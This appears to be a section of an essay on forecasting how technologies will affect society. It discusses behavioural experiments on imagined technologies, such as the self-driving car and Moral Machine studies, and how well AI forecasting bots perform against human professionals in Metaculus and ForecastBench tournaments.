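### Experiments on technologies that do not exist yet

Researchers may be able to collect evidence even earlier. *The science fiction science method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025) proposes running behavioural experiments on technologies that do not yet exist. Researchers simulate a future device or law, assign people at random to different versions, and record how those people behave and what they think. The simulation can be a written description, a mock-up of an app or a scene in virtual reality. Some experimenters have had a hidden person control a robot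 or chatbot to simulate abilities that machines did not yet have.

Their main example is their own work on self-driving cars, which began before such cars were on sale. In 2016 they published studies asking what a car should do if it could not avoid killing somebody. As citizens, people wanted cars to save as many lives as possible, but as customers they wanted cars that put the passengers first. Participants also reported whether they would buy a car that followed a given rule, and whether they would support a government that imposed it.

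The later Moral Machine experiment showed people pairs of accidents that differed in several ways at once, such as who would die and how many. By comparing many answers, the researchers could work out how much weight people gave each feature. They collected more than 40 million decisions from around the world and found differences between cultures. More recent studies put participants in virtual reality.

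The researchers name three reasons why such results may not hold. People today may be bad at guessing how they would behave as users. The real technology may differ from the imagined one. Earlier studies, for example, asked how people would feel about mind-improving nanotechnology that never arrived. Society may also change in the meantime, as when the COVID-19 pandemic made people more willing to accept care robots.

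They therefore recommend studying technologies that exist at least as small prototypes, and effects that are moderate and appear quickly. An experiment can test whether people would accept parents choosing an embryo's traits, but not how later generations would treat children whose parents had not chosen. For AI, they suggest studying narrow uses such as automated medical triage. They also worry that officials will take exact-looking figures too literally.

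Rahwan and colleagues say the car studies influenced policy recommendations and some legislation, but that does not show the studies were accurate. By 2024 driverless taxis were operating in San Francisco, and one of the most consequential official decisions about them concerned ordinary safety. The operator Cruise lost its licence, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a big part of why it fell behind its rival Waymo. The studies may have described people's moral preferences correctly, but regulators have seldom had to decide the question they addressed.

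The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Science Fiction Science* lists other successes, including a 2011 study of social media's power to mobilise people. Social networks already had hundreds of millions of users by 2011, so the study was hardly a forecast about a future technology. A better test will come from a 2025 study by Köbis and colleagues, which found that people can become more dishonest when they delegate a task to AI. The institute expects this to increase tax fraud, which auditors will be able to check if AI tax agents become common.

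This kind of experiment gives forecasters a number for the fourth question, about use, where they usually have the least data. It helps little with the fifth, because a few hundred volunteers can show how taxpayers might behave with an agent, but not how a finance committee will vote or what people will think of cheating after living with such agents for 20 years.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems might also make the forecasts. Metaculus tests them in seasonal tournaments, described in its *FutureEval* (2026). Developers enter forecasting bots, and a team of ten professional forecasters answers some of the same questions. In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, and the professionals answered 99 of them. Typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to list its shares by mid-March.

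The bots have improved quickly. In spring 2025 the professionals led the best bots by about 20 points per question. By summer 2026 their lead was 0.26 points, a statistical tie, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026). AFP reported that in September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines and which no AI had won before.

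ForecastBench, a separate test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has produced similar results. In October 2025, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses. By July 2026, the institute had published a post titled *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

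Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. They argued that much of the remaining error is unavoidable and that good human teams are already near the limit. A tie fits this prediction, and so does a gap that was about as small in spring 2026 as in summer. But the results could look the same if the bots were about to pull ahead. A few more seasons should show whether they do.

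We can infer little about long-run social questions from these results. The tournament questions resolve within months, and many concern companies or events that the news covers daily, so a bot's developer can quickly find out what went wrong and improve the bot. Nobody gets such quick feedback on a 25-year forecast about religion or family life. Skill on one kind of question also doesn't guarantee skill on another. The specialists who foresaw which countries would build nuclear weapons were no better than generalists on questions about borders.

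Testing AI systems on old questions would be quicker, but the training data of a model trained on text about the past 25 years already contains the answers. Developers can limit training to text written before a certain date, though an editor's later addition to one document can reveal a result. Few old social questions would have clear answers, for the reasons that frustrated Muehlhauser.

AI forecasters have the clear advantage that they can answer thousands of questions cheaply. They could forecast each of the five steps for every state or country and update the figures daily. That would suit governance, where similar laws come up in many places. It would help less with omissions unless a person or another program first thought of the right question. Advisers who consult the same model would also share its mistakes, and a published forecast that many governments trusted could change what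 they did.

Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) is a start on governance. The group, made up of political scientists who monitor American democracy, lists forecasts from three AI forecasting systems next to those of the Metaculus community and, for six events, of experts. Readers can sort the questions by horizon. If researchers put the same long-range questions to AI systems and to people now, they can score the five-year forecasts in 2031 and see whether the tie on quarterly questions also holds over five years.
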